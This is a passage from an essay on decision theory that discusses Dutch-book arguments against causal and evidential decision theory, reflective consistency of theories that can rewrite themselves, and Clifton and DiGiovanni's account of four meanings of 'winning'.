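The loss of $0.25 is an average payoff given the act, which is EDT's measure. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two sides disagree about what to "expect", so they extend the game to produce a guaranteed loss.

The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays him $0.20. She can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday. CDT treats her future choice like any other fact about the world, so on Monday she expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, and she pays the $0.20. If she had refused both offers, she would have lost nothing.

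A Dutch book is a series of deals that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. This one doesn't depend on EDT's way of evaluating acts, since an agent who follows CDT predicts on Monday that following it on Tuesday will lose money.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes another, which uses side bets. A follower of CDT uses her credences from before the choice to value a bet placed together with an act, but uses her credences given the act to value a bet offered just afterwards. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem and is undecided, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that the opaque box is full. While taking both boxes, she pays $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the box is full. A moment later she thinks the chance is 10%, so she sells the ticket for $20. She has lost $20 whatever the box contains. But an agent who foresaw the second deal could refuse the first. Oesterheld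 and Conitzer avoid this weakness by putting the fee before the purchase, and their buyer knows all the rules.

CDT and EDT both sometimes recommend paying to bind oneself. Under CDT, an agent would pay before the prediction to become a one-boxer. Under EDT, an agent who is about to see two transparent boxes would pay to become someone who leaves the $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer think these changes of mind are defensible because something happens in between. In the first case, the agent loses her influence over the box's contents, and in the second, her choice stops being evidence about them. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, so causalists can't defend the conflict between CDT's advice on those days in the same way.

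Despite this distinction, EDT still recommends paying fees that are certain to be wasted. In Wells's game with the light, Eva pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free. Whichever way the coin landed, she would have been $2,000 richer if she had looked and still taken the box for free. Her defenders can point out that seeing the light would have changed her evidence, but she still loses the $2,000. In 2015, Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against followers of EDT, based on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who doesn't know how often she has been woken.

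Causalists could also follow the policy they would have committed to at the start. On Monday, buying nothing on either day is certain to be better than paying the fee, so this rule avoids the Dutch book. But it doesn't prevent the average loss in the original game, where there is only one decision. The rule's advice also depends on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If we count the peppermint as her first decision, her best policy is to one-box, because on Thursday she could still influence the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her best policy is to two-box.

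### Would a theory choose to keep itself?

Some supporters of FDT propose a broader test. A theory passes if it is *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent who follows it and is able to switch theories would not expect to gain by doing so. This seems to avoid Oesterheld's difficulty, because the agent can evaluate the switch using her current theory's own measure.

CDT fails to recommend itself in some cases. Suppose an agent can rewrite her own decision procedure on Monday. One predictor scanned her on Sunday and filled a pair of boxes, and another will scan her on Tuesday and fill a second pair. Both are 90% reliable. CDT recommends becoming someone who takes both boxes from the first predictor but only one from the second, which gains her $799,000 more on average than taking both from the second. This replacement is neither EDT nor FDT, since both recommend taking one box from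 each predictor.

EDT also fails, because an agent who follows it would pay, before seeing the transparent boxes, to change how she will choose. An updateless agent would not, because she keeps following the policy that was best at the start.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a theory is right. Alphabetical decision theory picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If the options are "keep this rule" and "replace it", it recommends keeping itself. If they are "abandon this rule" and "keep it", it recommends giving itself up. Whether it passes depends on how the options are worded, which has no bearing on whether the theory is right.

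Failing the test may not refute a theory either. Changing one's decision procedure is an act, and CDT evaluates it by its effects, like any other act. A causalist can say that her theory is about which acts are rational, and that reasoning in some other way may sometimes be more profitable. Some people who favor CDT as an account of rational choice say they wouldn't build AI systems that consistently follow its advice. They are using one standard for acts and another for the design of agents, much as Parfit judged acts and dispositions separately. This is consistent, but it means their theory of rational choice can't also serve as a guide to designing agents.

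### Four meanings of "winning"

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend these doubts from decision theories to rules for forming beliefs. They distinguish four things people might mean by saying that a rule wins: it avoids options certain to be worse than some alternative, it does well in the long run, it has done well so far, or it gives the advice that seems right. In their view, none of these gives much guidance without further assumptions.

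Dutch books belong to the first kind. They rule out some behavior, but agents with very different beliefs can avoid them. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe an agent with imprecise credences who excludes the plans her credences clearly count against and picks any of the others. In the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, a reader asked whether she would still be safe from Dutch books if she chose a new plan at every step. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that in general she would also have to exclude plans that were certain to be worse from her earlier point of view. This falls well short of updateless choice, because she would still never have to do something that looks clearly worse to her now.

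They also mention a way to reject Dutch books spread over time. On the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice" view, rationality gives a person no special duty to cooperate with her past or future selves. The buyer on Monday and the buyer on Tuesday are like two people, each doing the best she can. Someone who accepts this view can pay the $0.20 without admitting to being irrational, but the original Adversarial Offer involves a single choice, so it remains a problem.

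Good long-run performance usually means that your results approach the best possible as you try various strategies and keep using the ones that have done best. This assumes that you can observe the results you care about and recover from mistakes. Clifton and DiGiovanni work on preventing catastrophes from AI, where both assumptions may be false.

The last meaning of winning is common in arguments about thought experiments. Many people feel that refusing to pay in the blackmail case obviously wins, and count this against EDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni allow that someone may have this intuition, but deny that it measures performance. They argue that if we judge a rule by whether it recommends refusing, we are no longer judging acts by their consequences. A critic of EDT could answer that refusing is supposed to have better consequences on average, but then we need to know whether the average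 includes people who never got a letter.

They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance. Their examples include Occam's razor and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them.

Some readers were unsure whom the authors were arguing against. One said he knew of nobody who thinks that avoiding certain losses is enough to determine what to do. Clifton replied that arguments from certain losses are a standard way to defend rules of rationality. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone thinks these arguments are enough on their own. Another reader thought "winning" was loose enough to cover fitting one's beliefs to the evidence or taking advice, so no separate principles were needed. The authors answered that they were objecting to this looseness.

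A third reader defended the idea that one-boxers win. He argued that an agent's choice in a situation can affect whether that situation ever arises. If a perfect predictor fills a transparent box only for people who would leave the $1,000, nobody ever sees a full box and takes both. The $1,001,000 in the payoff table is then not a real possibility, and a theory that recommends trying for it is mistaken.

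This gives "winning" a clearer meaning, but only if we already know which possibilities a choice can rule out. FDT's supporters think that a choice can rule out a past prediction, and causalists deny it. The argument is also harder to make about an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is 90% reliable, one in ten of the people who always take both boxes gets $1,001,000.
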